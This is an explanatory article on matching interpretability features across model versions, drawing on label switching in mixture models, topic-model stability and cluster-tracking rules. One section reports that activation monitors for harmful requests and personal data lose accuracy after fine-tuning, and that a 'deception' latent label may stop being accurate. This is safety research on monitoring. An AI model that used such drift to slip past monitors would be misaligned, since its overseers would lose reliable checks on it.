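# Whether learned features keep a stable identity across model checkpoints and retraining

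## What a feature is, and four senses in which it can stay the same

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations that neural networks use to turn inputs into outputs, and what the numbers in between represent. Researchers describe a network by its features, which are roughly the properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this request is harmful". Many of their findings are about change, such as that a feature appeared early in training, survived fine-tuning, or vanished. Every such finding depends on a rule for deciding whether features in two versions of a network are the same feature, and the rules in use can give opposite answers.

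### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In GPT-2 small, an early model that researchers still use, this vector has 768 numbers. Most work on features concerns the residual stream, a vector that every layer of a transformer (the standard language-model architecture) adds its output to.

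Each position in the vector is loosely called a neuron. Interpreting a network one neuron at a time works badly because neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network encodes many more features than its activations have dimensions, so features have to share neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still classes this as a hypothesis for large language models. Another explanation is that the whole set of features is rotated relative to the neuron axes. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), this produces polysemantic neurons even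 when the features are at right angles to one another, and nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

Either way, the remedy is to look for directions instead of neurons. A direction is a fixed vector in activation space, and a feature's strength on a given token is approximately how far the activation extends along it. The plausible directions depend on the part of the network. Inside a transformer's feed-forward blocks, a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, so the individual axes are meaningful. In the residual stream, as Barez and colleagues explain, no operation singles out an axis, and features may lie in any direction.

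### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that proposes a list of them by learning to rebuild activations from a few entries at a time. For an activation h, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it in two lines:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

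The top line is the encoder. Each row of the matrix W_enc gives a weighted sum of the activation's entries, b_enc shifts that sum, and the function σ sets the result to zero unless it is large enough. The output is z, a long list of non-negative numbers, nearly all zero. Each numbered entry is a latent. The bottom line is the decoder. Column i of W_dec is the decoder direction of latent i, and the reconstruction ĥ is the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its latent's value in z, plus a constant b_dec. The list of decoder directions is the dictionary. In their main experiments, Gerasimov and colleagues train dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2 and let 64 latents be active on any token.

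Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + αR(z), where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, R is a penalty that grows with the activity of the latents, and α sets the weight of the penalty. When α = 0, an SAE can copy the activation almost perfectly using dense latents that are no easier to interpret than the neurons. When α is very high, only a few latents stay active and much of the activation is missing from ĥ. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z, but choosing k involves the same compromise.

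This objective does not reward a dictionary for resembling an earlier one. The numbering of the latents is arbitrary, since swapping two latents changes no reconstruction. A different seed (the number that fixes a training run's random choices) can also produce a substantially different dictionary from the same data.

### The feature in the model and the latent in the dictionary

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses of the word "feature" in the literature: a neuron, a linear direction, an entry in a dictionary, and a node in a circuit. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes latents from features, which are usually conflated. A latent is one encoder–decoder pair in a trained dictionary, and a feature is the property of the model's representations or behaviour that the latent may capture.

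A model's features and an SAE's latents can change independently. If someone trains a new SAE on an unchanged model, the latents differ, but the model's features, however they are defined, stay the same because its weights have not changed. If someone fine-tunes the model and keeps the old SAE, the latents are identical but the features may have changed. "Latent 4,127 stopped firing after fine-tuning" is therefore an observation about the model and the SAE together, and it takes further work to establish what changed in the model itself.

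### Four criteria

The simplest criterion is that a feature stays the same if it keeps its latent number, such as 512. This criterion is meaningful only when the training procedure makes the numbers before and after correspond.

The most common criterion is direction, measured by the cosine similarity between two latents' decoder directions. This is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Gerasimov and colleagues count two latents as a match when the similarity is at least 0.7.

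One can also compare firing patterns instead of directions, by running both models on the same fixed inputs, recording the values each latent takes, and correlating the two records. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, accept a match at a correlation of 0.5 or more over 20,000 token positions. This method needs no common coordinate system, but its results depend on the inputs. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared five dictionaries of a tiny story-writing model by firing pattern, the disagreement was 2.6% larger on stories about family than on stories about animals, though this gap did not appear consistently in larger models.

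The last criterion is the effect on the output. Write F for everything the model computes after the layer in question. Removing latent i, with direction dᵢ, on an input changes the output by

eᵢ = F(h − zᵢdᵢ) − F(h),

and two latents have the same effect if these changes agree across inputs.

The four criteria do not all measure the same underlying quantity. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the similarity of two latents' directions puts no limit on how often they fire together, and vice versa, even in dictionaries that reconstruct perfectly. Suppose every activation lies along one direction and only its strength varies. One latent can cover strengths up to 2 and another the strengths above 2, so their cosine is 1 but they never fire on the same token. Or suppose every activation is an equal mix of two perpendicular directions. A dictionary can give each direction its own latent, and the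 two latents then always fire together even though their cosine is 0.

A latent's effect on the output depends on both its firing and its direction. If the later layers act linearly, the similarity between two latents' effects equals the similarity of their firing (measured like a correlation, but without subtracting the mean) multiplied by the cosine between their directions after the later layers have transformed them. This transformation can change the cosine drastically. For example, two latents with nearly parallel directions push the output in opposite ways if the later layers discard what the directions have in common and pass on only the small difference.

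High cosines can also be an artefact of how the SAE was trained. In the experiments of *Feature Lottery?* (2026), the decoder directions barely moved from their random starting values, with a matched cosine of 0.895 between the start and end of training. Matching on direction then gave scores close to 1 even for SAEs whose latents fired on unrelated tokens. *Feature Lottery?* concludes that a feature's identity lies in the tokens it fires on. This result is a fair reason to distrust the cosine when decoder directions barely move in training, but two latents that fire together can still affect the output differently.

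### A rotation that moves every direction and changes nothing else

The cosine can also fail the other way round, as an exact example shows. An orthogonal matrix Q (QᵀQ = I) transforms the whole activation space while keeping all lengths and angles. Suppose we rewrite the earlier weights so that every activation h becomes Qh, and replace each matrix W that multiplies the activation with WQᵀ. The product is then WQᵀQh = Wh, so the next computation receives the same numbers as before.

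Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that one can rotate an entire transformer in this way, from the token embeddings to the final output, without changing what it computes. Their theorem requires that the normalisation step between blocks only rescales vectors, as RMSNorm does. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which singles out one direction, but they show how to fold that subtraction into neighbouring weights to get an equivalent network that meets the requirement. *SliceGPT* rotates real models in order to delete their least important dimensions, and *QuaRot* (2024) rotates them to make four-bit arithmetic work better.

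If we rotate the dictionary along with the model, the encoder becomes W_encQᵀ, the decoder QW_dec and the decoder bias Qb_dec. The encoder then computes σ(W_encQᵀQh + b_enc) = z, the same values as before on every input. The reconstruction is Qĥ, and its error is the same size as before because Q preserves lengths. The rotated dictionary is therefore exactly as good an SAE for the new model as the old dictionary was for the old one. Removing latent i subtracts zᵢQdᵢ from Qh, the later layers undo the rotation, and the output changes by eᵢ, as it did in the original model. Only the directions differ, and the cosine between the old and new decoder directions is dᵢᵀQdᵢ, which can take any value from −1 to 1 depending on Q.

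A latent's direction can change while its effect on the output stays the same. Suppose a latent has direction (1, 0), the activation is (3, 0), and the next layer multiplies by weights (2, 0), which gives 6. After a quarter turn, the direction is (0, 1), the activation is (0, 3), and the weights are (0, 2), so the output is still 6. Removing the latent reduces the output to 0 in both models. In high dimensions, even a random rotation makes the old and new directions nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.04 in 512 dimensions.

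An auditor who did not know about the rotation would keep using the old dictionary. Its encoder row (1, 0), applied to the new activation (0, 3), gives zero.

| Criterion | Dictionary rotated with the model | Old dictionary kept |
|---|---|---|
| Latent number | same | same |
| Decoder direction | cosine 0 | cosine 1 |
| Firing pattern | identical | latent silent |
| Effect of removal | identical | none |

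With the old dictionary, the feature's number and direction match exactly, simply because nobody changed them. Yet the feature seems to have vanished from the model, even though the model's outputs are the same on every input.

Ordinary training may gradually produce something close to a rotation. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared checkpoints at steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one training run of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, by applying an SAE trained on one checkpoint to the other. The SAE's explained variance was 0.91 on its own checkpoint. On the other it was −0.86, which is worse than a constant guess, but fitting a single rotation between the two sets of activations raised it to 0.73. The result covers one layer of one small model, and the remaining gap from 0.91 means that rotation was not the whole change.

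Stecher and colleagues report a related pattern in two larger Pythia models. They followed about fifty long-lived latents in each and found that firing patterns at step 1,000 already resembled the final ones, while the cosine to the final direction was still near chance. Because they selected these latents by matching on firing, the selection partly explains the early agreement in firing, but it doesn't explain the low cosines.

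### Three things that people call retraining

How far feature directions are likely to move depends on what is retrained. Continuing a model's pretraining to a later checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) or fine-tuning it starts from the existing weights, so the old coordinates are at least a reasonable first guess. Two models trained from different seeds need not share coordinates in the residual stream, so a low cosine similarity between their feature directions is little evidence that the features differ until the two spaces are aligned. Retraining only the SAE dictionary doesn't change the model, so every difference comes from the SAE.

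Studies of how features develop often train a new SAE on each checkpoint of a model, so both the model and the SAE change between checkpoints. If a latent has no counterpart at the next checkpoint, the model may have lost the feature, or the new SAE may have divided up the same activations differently. A missing counterpart alone is not enough to tell which happened.

Researchers link dictionaries across versions of a model in three ways. In matching, they train the dictionaries separately, then use a similarity score to find which latents correspond. In a warm start, they start training each new dictionary from the previous one's weights, so each latent keeps its number. In joint training, they fit one dictionary, called a crosscoder, to several versions at once, with shared latent activations and a separate decoder for each version. With a warm start or joint training, researchers assume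 from the outset which latents correspond, and that assumption can be wrong without any score to show it.

### Monitors and audits after a model update

Developers increasingly monitor deployed models with small classifiers, often a single direction, that flag activations resembling a harmful request or a leak of personal data. They then update the model without updating the monitor. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained such classifiers on two open models, froze them, and tested them after twelve kinds of update to the models. After quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, accuracy (measured as the area under the ROC curve) fell by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, it fell by at least that much in 43% of cases. Monitors for personal data were affected most.

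The updated models had kept most of the information. In the terms used above, they still made the distinction, but the direction had moved. Classifiers that Duan retrained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, and realigning the new activations with the old ones, without any labels, repaired all 111 failures in the repair test. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found the same difference between fine-tuning and quantization. After a seven-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on 256 refusal examples, standard classifiers lost 8.1 points, while classifiers that describe an activation by its similarity to a set of reference examples lost at most about one point on average.

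Dictionaries face the same problem, and it matters more for them because their latents have labels. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) includes a baseline that uses an SAE with 256 latents, trained only on the original model and then frozen. The baseline applies this SAE at every fine-tuning checkpoint to predict misbehaviour that spreads beyond the fine-tuning task. These predictions can succeed even if the latents no longer represent what they once did, since any drift may carry information. But if an auditor finds that a latent labelled "deception" is inactive and concludes that fine-tuning removed the feature, that conclusion depends on the label still being accurate.

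## Label switching in mixture models and topic models

Statisticians faced the problem of arbitrary numbering long before sparse autoencoders existed. The standard example is the mixture model, which treats data as coming from several groups, with no record of which observation belongs to which. Karl Pearson fitted one in 1894 to the forehead-to-body ratios of 1,000 crabs. W. F. R. Weldon had supplied the measurements and suggested that the crabs came from two subspecies.

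### Why the numbers switch

A mixture of K groups, or components, gives an observation x the probability density

p(x) = π₁f(x; φ₁) + … + π_K f(x; φ_K),

where πⱼ is component j's share of the population and φⱼ holds its parameters, such as its mean and variance. Renumbering the components only changes the order of the terms in the sum, so it leaves the likelihood of the data exactly as it was. There are K! ways to number K components, which is 2 for two components and 720 for six, and all of them fit equally well.

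This hardly matters to someone who wants a single best-fitting set of parameters. Egidi, Pappadà and colleagues (2015) point out in *Relabelling in Bayesian mixture models by pivotal units* that every equivalent solution leads to the same conclusions. It matters a great deal in Bayesian statistics, where the result is a probability distribution over parameter settings, called the posterior. Statisticians usually explore the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves from one parameter setting to another and spends more time at the more probable ones. If the prior assumptions treat all components alike, every peak of the posterior has K! copies. When the sampler crosses from one copy to another, the components stay the same but their numbers change, which statisticians call label switching.

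Suppose a mixture has two components of equal weight, with means 0 and 4. The settings (0, 4) and (4, 0) describe the same mixture, and a sampler that switches freely between them spends half its time near each. The average sampled mean is therefore ½·0 + ½·4 = 2 for both components, although neither is centred on 2.

Jasra, Holmes and Stephens (2005), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods and the Label Switching Problem*, found the same effect with Pearson's crabs. They fitted two components and shuffled the labels in the output to show the full effect of label switching. Both components got the same average mean, and every crab had a probability of about one half of belonging to component 1. The sampled means still clustered around two distinct values, but averaging by component number hid the two groups.

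Labels can also switch between runs rather than within one. Stephens (1997), in *Bayesian Methods for Mixtures of Normal Distributions*, fitted mixtures to the velocities of 82 galaxies. With three components, the labels stayed fixed throughout each run. Eleven runs from different random starts all gave components near 10, 20 and 34 (in thousands of kilometres per second), but the component near 20 was labelled 1 in one run and 3 in another. With six components, the labels switched often within a single run.

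Component numbers that stay the same throughout a run can mean that the sampler is stuck. When Jasra and colleagues simulated data from four well-separated components, a common type of sampler recovered the four means well but stayed in one of the 24 equivalent numberings for 150,000 steps. They count this as a failure to converge, because a sampler that cannot reach the other numberings might also miss a different explanation of the data. Stephens, by contrast, argues that exploring one numbering thoroughly is enough, since the others are equivalent.

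### Putting the components in order

The obvious remedy is to impose an order, for example by always giving number 1 to the component with the smallest mean. This works for means of 0 and 4. It fails when components overlap in the quantity used for sorting, as the six-component galaxy model shows. Jasra and colleagues compared the average means after sorting with those from a relabelling algorithm, which they consider close to correct:

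| Component | Sorted by mean | Relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.07 | 9.71 |
| 2 | 16.46 | 19.01 |
| 3 | 19.90 | 19.88 |
| 4 | 22.21 | 22.71 |
| 5 | 25.62 | 22.86 |
| 6 | 34.84 | 32.92 |

Sorting gives label 1 to whichever component has the smallest mean in each sample. The average of these smallest means can't exceed the average for any one component, so sorting pushes the bottom estimate down and, similarly, the top one up. In the middle, components 4 and 5 have relabelled means only 0.15 apart. If the uncertainty in each is much larger than that, sorting swaps them in nearly half the samples, even if their widths or weights would have told them apart.

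When data have several dimensions, there is usually no natural quantity to sort by, and Jasra and colleagues call finding a suitable constraint "almost impossible". A decoder direction in GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates, and none is an obvious choice for ordering a dictionary.

### Relabelling by minimum loss

Relabelling renumbers the components in each sample after the sampler has run, without changing the sampler itself, so that the samples agree as closely as possible. Stephens's algorithm alternates two steps until nothing changes. It computes a typical version of each component under the current numbering, then renumbers the components in each sample to match those typical versions as closely as possible.

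Suppose three samples of the two means are (0.1, 3.9), (4.2, −0.1) and (−0.2, 4.1). The averages are about 1.4 and 2.6. The squared distance from the second sample to these averages is 15.5, but only 4.6 if its two numbers are swapped, so the algorithm swaps them. The other two samples stay as they are. The new averages are −0.07 and 4.07, and another pass changes nothing.

Each pass lowers the total loss or leaves it unchanged, and the number of possible numberings is finite, so the algorithm always stops, but it may stop at a poor solution. With only the samples (0, 4) and (4, 0), both averages start at 2 and swapping labels doesn't change the loss, so the algorithm stops without relabelling either sample. Stephens therefore recommends running it from several starting points. On the six-component galaxy model, relabelling recovered components near 10 and 34, as in the three-component model,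 and four components in place of the one near 20.

The loss determines what counts as "closest". One of Stephens's algorithms compares the components' weighted densities. The version he published in *Dealing with label switching in mixture models* (2000) compares each observation's probabilities of belonging to each component. For learned dictionaries, the equivalent is matching features by firing pattern instead of by direction.

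Jasra and colleagues object that relabelling amounts to an implicit ordering constraint. On the crab data, for example, it simply put the smaller mean first. They argue that the user has changed the statistical model without saying so, and that another loss function could have imposed a different constraint. Stephens had already defended revising the model as reasonable because we need to be able to interpret the components. In practice, different relabelling algorithms tend to give similar results when the data have only one real explanation, so the objection matters most when there are several.

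*Relabelling Algorithms for Large Dataset Mixture Models* (Zhu and Fan, 2014) describes methods based on loss functions as the most popular remedy for label switching, but finds many of them too slow for large datasets.

### Quantities that do not depend on the numbering

Renumbering the components changes neither the overall density p(x) nor the probability that two given observations came from the same component. In the example with means 0 and 4, a sampler that constantly switches labels still correctly estimates the probability that observations at 0.3 and 3.8 came from the same component. Egidi and colleagues note that one can ignore relabelling for such quantities.

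Jasra and colleagues find this approach the most satisfactory in principle because it adds no hidden constraint. They use it when they want a single result, such as one clustering of the data. But each new question requires its own loss function and often a computationally demanding search for the answer that minimises it. The approach also cannot answer a question about a particular component, such as its mean, until the analyst identifies that component by something other than its number.

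### Repeated runs of a topic model

Label switching in topic models more closely resembles the problem in dictionaries, because topic models have more components and each is a long vector. A topic model finds recurring themes in unlabeled documents. In the most widely used kind, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a topic is a probability distribution over words, and each document is a mixture of topics. An article about the finances of a football club might draw 60% of its words from a topic dominated by "game", "team" and "season" and 40% from one dominated by "bank", "debt" and "shares". The user chooses the number of topics, the algorithm starts from random values, and the topics come out in no particular order.

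Comparing two runs requires pairing their topics first. Belford, Mac Namee and Greene (2017), in *Stability of Topic Modeling via Matrix Factorization*, represented each topic by its ten top words and measured similarity by the Jaccard index, the number of words two lists share divided by the number of distinct words across both. In one run on *New York Times* articles, the top words for sport included "coach", "points" and "football". In another, they included "yankees", "mets" and "nets". The two lists share five of their fifteen distinct words, a Jaccard index of 0.33, though both topics are clearly about sport.

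Over 100 runs on each of ten collections, the average similarity of paired LDA topics ranged from 0.53 to 0.86. For comparison, two ten-word lists that share seven words score 0.54. The same average could result from every topic changing a little or from a few topics disappearing while most stayed the same. Belford and colleagues note that topics appear and disappear between runs.

### The best one-to-one pairing

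To pair the topics, Belford and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Stephens solved the same problem, known as the assignment problem, each time his algorithm renumbered a sample. Suppose one run produced components A and B, another produced X and Y, and the similarities are:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.10 |

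A greedy method matches the most similar pair first, A with X at 0.90. That leaves B with Y at 0.10, for a total similarity of 1.00. Pairing A with Y and B with X gives 0.80 + 0.85 = 1.65. The greedy total is lower because the method matches X to A, which is also similar to Y, and leaves B without a good match.

The Hungarian algorithm finds the better pairing by minimizing total dissimilarity, defined here as 1 minus the similarity. The dissimilarities are 0.10 and 0.20 for A, and 0.15 and 0.90 for B. Subtracting the smallest value in each row leaves 0 and 0.10 for A, and 0 and 0.75 for B. Subtracting the smallest remaining value in each column leaves 0 and 0 for A, and 0 and 0.65 for B. Every complete pairing uses each row and each column once, so these subtractions lower all the totals equally and cannot change which pairing is best. A complete pairing made only of zeros must be optimal,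 and the only one is A–Y with B–X. In larger tables, the zeros may not allow a complete pairing at first, so the algorithm adjusts the values until they do.

Checking every pairing would take K! comparisons, over 3.6 million for ten components, whereas the Hungarian algorithm's running time grows with K³. In practice, its matches may be only slightly better than those of a greedy method. Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Repeatability is not recovery*, tried both on LDA topics and chose the greedy method because the results hardly differed. The choice matters when several components have the same closest match, as A and B do with X.

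### What carries over to dictionaries

An SAE has the same symmetry as a mixture, since renumbering its latents doesn't change its reconstructions. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has 16,384! equivalent numberings. Dictionaries trained from different seeds are like Stephens's three-component runs, each with its own fixed but arbitrary numbering. Averaging the direction of latent 512 across seeds therefore makes no more sense than reporting a component centred on 2.

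The remedies for label switching also apply to learned dictionaries, with the same limits. Reconstruction error, the average number of active latents, and whether two tokens share an active latent do not depend on how the latents are numbered, so researchers can compare them across dictionaries without matching latents. Claiming that a particular feature survived fine-tuning does require relabelling the latents so that they correspond. The Hungarian algorithm can do this, although doubling the size of the dictionary multiplies the computation by about eight.

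The choice of similarity score matters more for dictionaries than for mixtures. A mixture component's weight, mean and variance set its density and help determine its share of each observation, so comparing components by their parameters is closely tied to comparing them by their shares. An SAE latent's direction is not tied to its firing pattern in this way, so the best pairing by direction may differ from the best pairing by firing pattern.

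### Components without a counterpart

Relabelling can match components across runs only if the runs found the same components and differ only in how they number them. The components themselves can differ, even with one model and one dataset. When Stephens fitted the galaxy data with three heavier-tailed components, the means were usually near 10, 20 and 23, but for about 300 steps the upper two were instead near 21 and at least 30. Renumbering cannot turn one of these solutions into the other. Stephens calls this "genuine" multimodality, as opposed to the "symmetric" kind that causes label switching. Dictionaries trained on the same model from different seeds also differ in more than their numbering.

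In *TopicCheck*, Chuang, Roberts and colleagues aligned 50 runs of one topic model on 13,250 political blog posts, with all settings held constant. Topics about Barack Obama and John McCain appeared in all 50 runs, and one about the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan appeared in 49. A broad topic about the economy appeared in only half. The other runs had a topic on taxes, one on the financial crisis, or both, and no run had both of these and the broad economy topic.

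One-to-one assignment would hide this, because it matches every component to another, even if the match is poor. A missing counterpart can also spoil a good match elsewhere. Suppose the similarities are 0.9 for A–X, 0.5 for A–Y, 0.5 for B–X and 0 for B–Y. The Hungarian algorithm maximizes total similarity, so it chooses A–Y and B–X, which total 1.0, over A–X and B–Y, which total 0.9. It does this even though the natural reading is that A matches X, while B and Y match nothing. If a researcher then discards pairs below 0.7, none remain, and A seems to have no counterpart. Discarding the weak similarities before the assignment, and allowing components to stay unpaired, would have kept A–X.

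Chuang and colleagues avoid forced matches by using what they call up-to-one alignment. Every topic from every run starts in its own group, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two most similar groups, as long as their similarity exceeds a threshold and the merged group would not contain two topics from the same run. A topic with no good match stays alone, so the results show which topics are unmatched. The drawback is that the user has to choose the threshold. A looser threshold revealed more groups, some with topics from as few as 3 of the 50 runs.

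When two models have different numbers of components, one-to-one matching leaves some components unmatched. *Exploring Topic Trends in COVID-19 Research Literature using Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (2025) reports that raising the number of topics to 40 produced separate topics for sleep problems, stroke and stem cells. If the 40 topics are matched to those of the 20-topic version, at least 20 are unmatched, even if the smaller model covered their content within broader topics.

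Components can match well between runs without being real. Magsarjav and colleagues generated 50 collections of documents from ten known topics and fitted LDA 50 times to each. The fitted topics generally resembled one another more than they resembled the true ones, except when the true topics had no words in common and the comparison used only the top ten words. Fixing the starting point is also an easy way to produce agreement. When Belford and colleagues replaced random starting values with ones computed from the data, topics from another kind of model became perfectly repeatable on eight of their ten collections. They warn that arbitrary fixed values would also make the results repeatable, but would not make the topics more accurate.

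## Tracking clusters and topics that split, merge, appear and vanish

When researchers fit a topic model several times to the same documents, any differences between the runs come from the method. Data collected over time can themselves change, so a group with no counterpart in the next snapshot may really have vanished. In the 2000s, data-mining researchers who followed customers, phone users and news topics named such changes and developed rules for detecting them. They also linked snapshots in the three ways that interpretability researchers now link dictionaries: matching, warm starts and joint fitting.

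### Events defined by shared members

A widely used set of definitions comes from MONIC ("monitoring clusters"), a 2006 framework. In *MONIC and Followups on Modeling and Monitoring Cluster Transitions*, its creators, Spiliopoulou, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2013), define a cluster as the set of points it contains. This definition works with any clustering algorithm and still applies if the coordinates change, as when new words appear in a stream of documents. Comparing latents by firing pattern has the same advantage.

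For an old cluster X and a new cluster Y, the overlap is the share of X's members that are now in Y:

overlap(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X|.

The overlap of X with Y can differ from the overlap of Y with X. If all 100 members of X end up in a cluster Y of 1,000, the first overlap is 1 and the second is 0.1.

MONIC compares this number with two thresholds, one for survival (between 0.5 and 1) and a lower one for splits. Atif and Leisch (2022), in *clusTransition*, a software package for MONIC, give these rules:

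- X survives as Y if their overlap exceeds the survival threshold and no other old cluster overlaps Y that much.
- Two or more old clusters merge into Y if each of them overlaps Y by more than the survival threshold. Other descriptions of MONIC call this absorption.
- X splits if it overlaps each of several new clusters by more than the split threshold, and these overlaps add up to more than the survival threshold.
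- X disappears if it does not survive, merge or split.
- Y emerges if it did not result from a survival, merger or split.

MONIC therefore counts a cluster as having disappeared or emerged only when no other transition applies. A cluster can "emerge" even if all of its members were together in an old cluster the day before, as long as they were too small a part of it. *A time resolved clustering method revealing longterm structures* (2019) defines birth and death more strictly. A cluster is born only if none of its members belonged to another tracked cluster at the previous step, and it dies only if none of its members are still present. Most clusters that emerge under MONIC's rules would not count as births under this definition.

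Members can also leave the data. *Dynamic Cluster Analysis to Detect and Track Novelty in Network Telescopes* (Huang, Gioacchini and colleagues, 2024) adapts MONIC to computers that send unsolicited internet traffic. Only a fifth of these computers were active for three days or more, so the paper divides the overlap by the share of X's members that are still active. If 50 of 100 computers stop sending traffic and 40 of the other 50 stay together, this correction raises the overlap from 0.4 to 0.8, and the cluster survives at the paper's threshold of 0.65. Researchers don't need the correction for latents if they run every checkpoint on the same tokens.

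A cluster can survive and still change. After MONIC identifies the surviving clusters, it checks them for changes in size, compactness or location, which Spiliopoulou and colleagues call internal transitions. Atif and Leisch measure a change of location as the distance between the old and new centres divided by the smaller of the two radii. Membership therefore determines whether a cluster is the same one, and its movement is measured afterwards. One could treat latents the same way, using firing patterns to decide which latents correspond and then reporting the cosine between their directions as a measure of how far the feature has moved. A low cosine would then count as a change in the feature rather than its disappearance.

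### One latent becomes two

Suppose a latent fires on 800 of 10,000 tokens. At the next checkpoint, one latent fires only on 600 of those tokens, another fires only on the remaining 200, and no latent fires on exactly the original 800. The old latent's overlaps with the two new ones are 600/800 = 0.75 and 200/800 = 0.25.

Correlations between firing patterns give a similar picture. If each pattern records only whether the latent fires, and the new latent fires on b of the a tokens that the old one fired on, out of N in all, the correlation is

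√( b(N − a) / (a(N − b)) ).

This is about 0.86 for the larger new latent and 0.48 for the smaller one. With a cutoff of 0.5, one-to-one matching pairs the old latent with the larger new one and counts the smaller one as a birth. Lowering the cutoff to 0.4 would not change this, because the old latent is already matched.

MONIC's rules give various answers:

| Rule | Survival threshold | Split threshold | Result |
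|---|---|---|---|
| MONIC, checking survival first | 0.5 | 0.2 | one survival, one birth |
| MONIC | 0.8 | 0.2 | one split |
| Package defaults, 2021 manual | 0.7 | 0.3 | one survival, one birth |
| Package defaults, Atif and Leisch | 0.8 | 0.3 | one disappearance, two births |
| Huang and colleagues' rules | 0.8 | 0.3 | one split, two births |

The third and fourth rows come from the same software. Its manual, *Monitor Changes in Cluster Solutions of Dynamic Datasets* (Atif, 2021), sets the survival threshold to 0.7, which the larger latent passes. The later article sets it to 0.8, which the larger latent fails, and the smaller latent is below the split threshold, so the feature has not split either. A user who accepted the defaults would conclude that the feature survived under the manual's threshold but died under the article's.

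The last two rows use the same thresholds but define a split differently. Atif and Leisch require at least two pieces above the split threshold, whereas Huang and colleagues require only one, as long as no piece is large enough to count as the survivor. Under their rules, both pieces also count as newly emerged, because neither has a strong match among the old clusters.

The first row meets the conditions for both survival and a split, since 0.75 and 0.25 each exceed 0.2 and together exceed 0.5. Whoever applies the rules has to decide which takes priority. Huang and colleagues allow a split only when there is no strong match.

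The result also depends on the direction of time. If the two smaller latents come first and the large one second, each smaller latent has an overlap of 1 with the large one, so Atif and Leisch's rules classify the change as a merger at any threshold below 1. If the large latent comes first, the same rules classify the change as a survival, a split or a disappearance, depending on the settings.

None of these names is wrong, and we can't tell from the firing data which is best. If the old latent fired on legal text, and one new latent fires on contracts and the other on court judgments, "split" seems natural. If the larger new latent still fires on all kinds of legal text and the smaller one now also fires on passages in capital letters, it is more natural to say that the feature survived with a narrower range. A count of births or splits during training means little without the rule and thresholds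 used to produce it, and ideally the overlaps too.

MONIC also assumes that each observation belongs to exactly one cluster, as Atif and Leisch note, but a token usually activates dozens of latents. Adding up overlaps can therefore count the same tokens more than once. If two new latents both fire on the same 400 of the old latent's 800 tokens, their overlaps of 0.5 each add up to 1, although together they cover only half of those tokens. Counting the tokens on which at least one new latent fires avoids this double counting.

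Latents that fire almost everywhere cause a worse problem. A latent active on 9,000 of the 10,000 tokens would, by chance, fire on about 720 of any 800. Its overlap with every unrelated latent would be about 0.9, and MONIC would classify it as having absorbed most of the dictionary. In this case the correlation is zero and the Jaccard index is only 720/9,080, or 0.08.

### Following groups through many snapshots

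Network researchers faced the same questions about communities, or densely linked groups of people. Greene, Doyle and Cunningham (2011), in *Tracking the Evolution of Communities in Dynamic Social Networks*, find the communities in each snapshot separately, then build a timeline for each community. They compare every new community with the most recent one in each existing timeline, and link the two if their Jaccard index exceeds a threshold θ. They rejected the Hungarian algorithm because it allows each community at most one partner, which rules out splits and mergers.

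Under their rules, a community that matches nothing starts a new timeline. When two timelines match the same new community, they merge and share it from then on. When one timeline matches two new communities, it branches, and both branches keep the common history. A timeline ends only after several snapshots in a row without a match (three in their experiments), so a community can be missing for a while and come back. The same allowance would help track latents that go unmatched at one checkpoint and reappear at the next.

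In the 800-token example, the Jaccard indices are again 0.75 and 0.25. With θ = 0.1, the feature splits. With θ = 0.3, it continues with a 25% contraction, and the smaller latent counts as a birth.

To see which thresholds work, Greene and colleagues generated artificial networks of 15,000 people over ten snapshots, with known communities and events. In networks where each person belonged to one community, θ = 0.1 recovered the communities with little or no loss of accuracy over time. Stricter thresholds did worse as more people switched communities between snapshots. When 30% or more switched at each step, θ = 0.5 gave worse results than pooling all the snapshots and ignoring time.

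The arithmetic of the Jaccard index explains most of this. If two communities of equal size share a fraction s of their members, their index is s/(2 − s). At 70% shared, it is 0.54, barely above the threshold of 0.5. Below two thirds, it is less than 0.5, so a community can keep most of its members and still count as dead.

A lower threshold is not always better, however. When every person belonged to three communities, strict thresholds worked well for communities that changed size or came and went, although loose ones were still the most accurate for splits and mergers. Dictionaries are more like these overlapping networks, since each token activates many latents. The tests scored whether the right people were grouped together, not whether each event was labelled correctly, so they provide little evidence about how reliable a count of splits would be.

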